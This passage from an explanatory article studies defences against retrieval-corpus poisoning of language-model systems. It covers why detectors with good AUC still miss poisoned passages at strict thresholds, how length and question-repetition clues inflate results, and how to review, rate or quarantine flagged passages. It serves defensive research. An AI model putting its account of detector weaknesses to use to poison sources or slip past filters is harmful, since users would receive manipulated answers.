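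The evidence is limited because Kumar and Sahaym used 40 evaluation questions per collection and wrote their own version of RAGuard, as the original code wasn't available to them. In most of their other tests, they generated the poisoned passages with their own software, which imitated published attacks. They did run the released code of two other detectors, which group similar passages together, and the performance of those detectors fell much less when the clue disappeared. The comparison on the PoisonedRAG passages is still persuasive because it changed only one thing.

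A test of conditional perplexity would need the same precaution. If the template includes the user's question, as in *ConSens*, a passage that repeats the question has lower perplexity because the repeated tokens are very predictable, regardless of how well the passage fits the facts. The test set should therefore match poisoned and good passages as closely as possible in length, repetition and overlap with the question, and the tester should check whether word count alone can separate them.

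### Ranking well and deciding badly

The perplexity filter in the table missed every poisoned passage, even though its AUC of 0.773 is well above guessing.

A detector can have an AUC well above chance and still catch no poisoned passages at a strict threshold, because the AUC compares every good passage with every poisoned one, while the result at a strict threshold depends only on the highest scores. Suppose there are 100 good passages and 10 poisoned ones. If 77 of the good passages score lower than all the poisoned ones and the other 23 score higher, the AUC is 0.77. A threshold that flags one good passage in 100 is higher than every poisoned score, so it catches none of them. To catch any, the tester would have to accept a false-positive rate of at least 23%.

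The same can happen with a much better AUC. If 1% of good passages score higher than all the poisoned ones, and the rest score lower, the AUC is 0.99, yet the filter catches no poisoned passages at any false-positive rate below 1%. Ordinary text corpora probably have a similar upper tail of garbled tables, part numbers and lists of names. In Kumar and Sahaym's test, loosening the perplexity threshold to allow a 5% false-positive rate still missed 80.9% of the poisoned passages.

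The threshold can also be in the wrong place. Kumar and Sahaym trained a scorer to estimate the probability that a passage was poisoned, and flagged passages that scored above a fixed value. On medical passages it made no mistakes until they equalised the lengths of good and poisoned text. It then missed 98.6% of the poisoned passages, even though these still tended to score higher than the good ones (AUC 0.953). A threshold set for a 5% false-positive rate would have missed only 32.1%.

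A tester can repair that failure by taking a new percentile from clean text and accepting more false alarms. Changing the threshold doesn't help when the detector's scores no longer separate clean text from the text it is meant to catch. When Kumar and Sahaym removed both the length clue and the repeated question from the medical passages, the AUC fell to about 0.50, and moving the threshold made almost no difference. *Trustworthy RAG* reports a similar limit. Its detector caught at most 40% of the poison in a mixed test, and adjusting the threshold did not recover the rest, which required outside knowledge to detect.

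For conditional perplexity, the most informative single figure would be the miss rate at a false-positive rate the operator could accept, reported alongside the AUC. Comparisons between detectors should use the same false-positive rate for each. Kumar and Sahaym say that a filter that misses nothing but flags more than half of the good text is not a detector.

### What to do with a flagged passage

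When a detector flags a passage, the first check should be where the passage came from and when. The system's own records of who uploaded it are much better evidence than a name or date in the text, which anyone can fake. If the passage contradicts an old guideline, a confirmed upload from the committee that issues the guidelines will often be enough to resolve the flag.

If such checks feed an automatic trust rating for each source, only confirmed cases of poisoning should count against a source, because false alarms can lower the ratings of honest ones. Kumar and Sahaym analyzed a rating in which poisoned passages count for longer than good ones. If the system starts by assuming that 5% of passages are poisoned, an honest source falls below its initial rating once reviewers wrongly mark about 1.3% of its passages as poison. Wikipedia's rate of internal contradictions is more than twice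 that.

A verifier can then reduce the number of flags that people have to read. Its prompt should contain the flagged sentence, the relevant facts, and the question of whether the facts contradict the sentence. Asking a model whether a document looks poisoned is much less promising. When GPT-4o mini had to tell poisoned documents from benign ones in *MIRAGE* (2025), it caught only 2.6% of the fluent poisoned ones, though it raised no false alarms.

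Suppose the verifier checks the 10,040 passages that the 1% filter flagged in the corpus of a million, and confirms 80% of the poisoned ones and 5% of the good ones. That would leave 32 poisoned passages and about 500 good ones. The real number of good ones could be much higher, because a verifier that works properly will also confirm honest contradictions and corrections.

People have to judge the remaining flags, which takes time. Annotators hired by Semnani and colleagues spent an average of 6.5 minutes on each fact, with the evidence already gathered. At that rate, 532 flags would take about 58 hours and 10,040 would take nearly 1,100 hours. Good presentation helps. In a trial, eight experienced Wikipedia editors each spent half an hour looking for inconsistencies in one article with CLAIRE's highlights and explanations, and half an hour on another article with any other tools they liked.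 They found 64.7% more inconsistencies per hour with CLAIRE, although some complained about its speed and false alarms.

Comparing the burden of a review with the harm from each kind of error can show which flags deserve a person's attention. Kumar and Sahaym describe a scheme in which a passage passes, goes to a reviewer or gets blocked, though their main experiments didn't test the review option. Suppose that, compared with wrongly blocking a good passage, a review is a tenth as bad and passing a poisoned one is 20 times as bad. If reviewers make no mistakes, the least harmful policy on average is to pass anything with less than a 0.5% chance of being poisoned, block anything with more than a 90% chance and review the rest. Passages flagged by the 1% filter have an average 0.4% chance of being poisoned, so a typical one wouldn't justify a review without further evidence.

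Many research systems just delete what they flag. *Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation against Poisoning Attacks* defends this on the grounds that the clean texts RAGuard removes are generally irrelevant or of low quality. Its experiments measured accuracy on fixed sets of questions with known answers, so they could not have shown much harm from deleting corrections. Correct deletions can also cause problems. Kumar and Sahaym ran TrustRAG, a filter that removes groups of suspiciously similar passages, on the five passages retrieved for each of 100 targeted questions. It left no passages for 84 of them, so the language model would have had to answer those from memory, possibly without the user knowing.

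A flagged passage should therefore go into quarantine, where it can't influence answers but a reviewer can restore it. The system should record the score, the threshold, the facts used and the final decision, so that the operator can tell if the filter has begun to reject every revision from a legitimate source. If quarantine leaves too little evidence for an answer, the system can retrieve more passages, as RAGuard does when its filter removes everything, or tell the user that its sources are under review.
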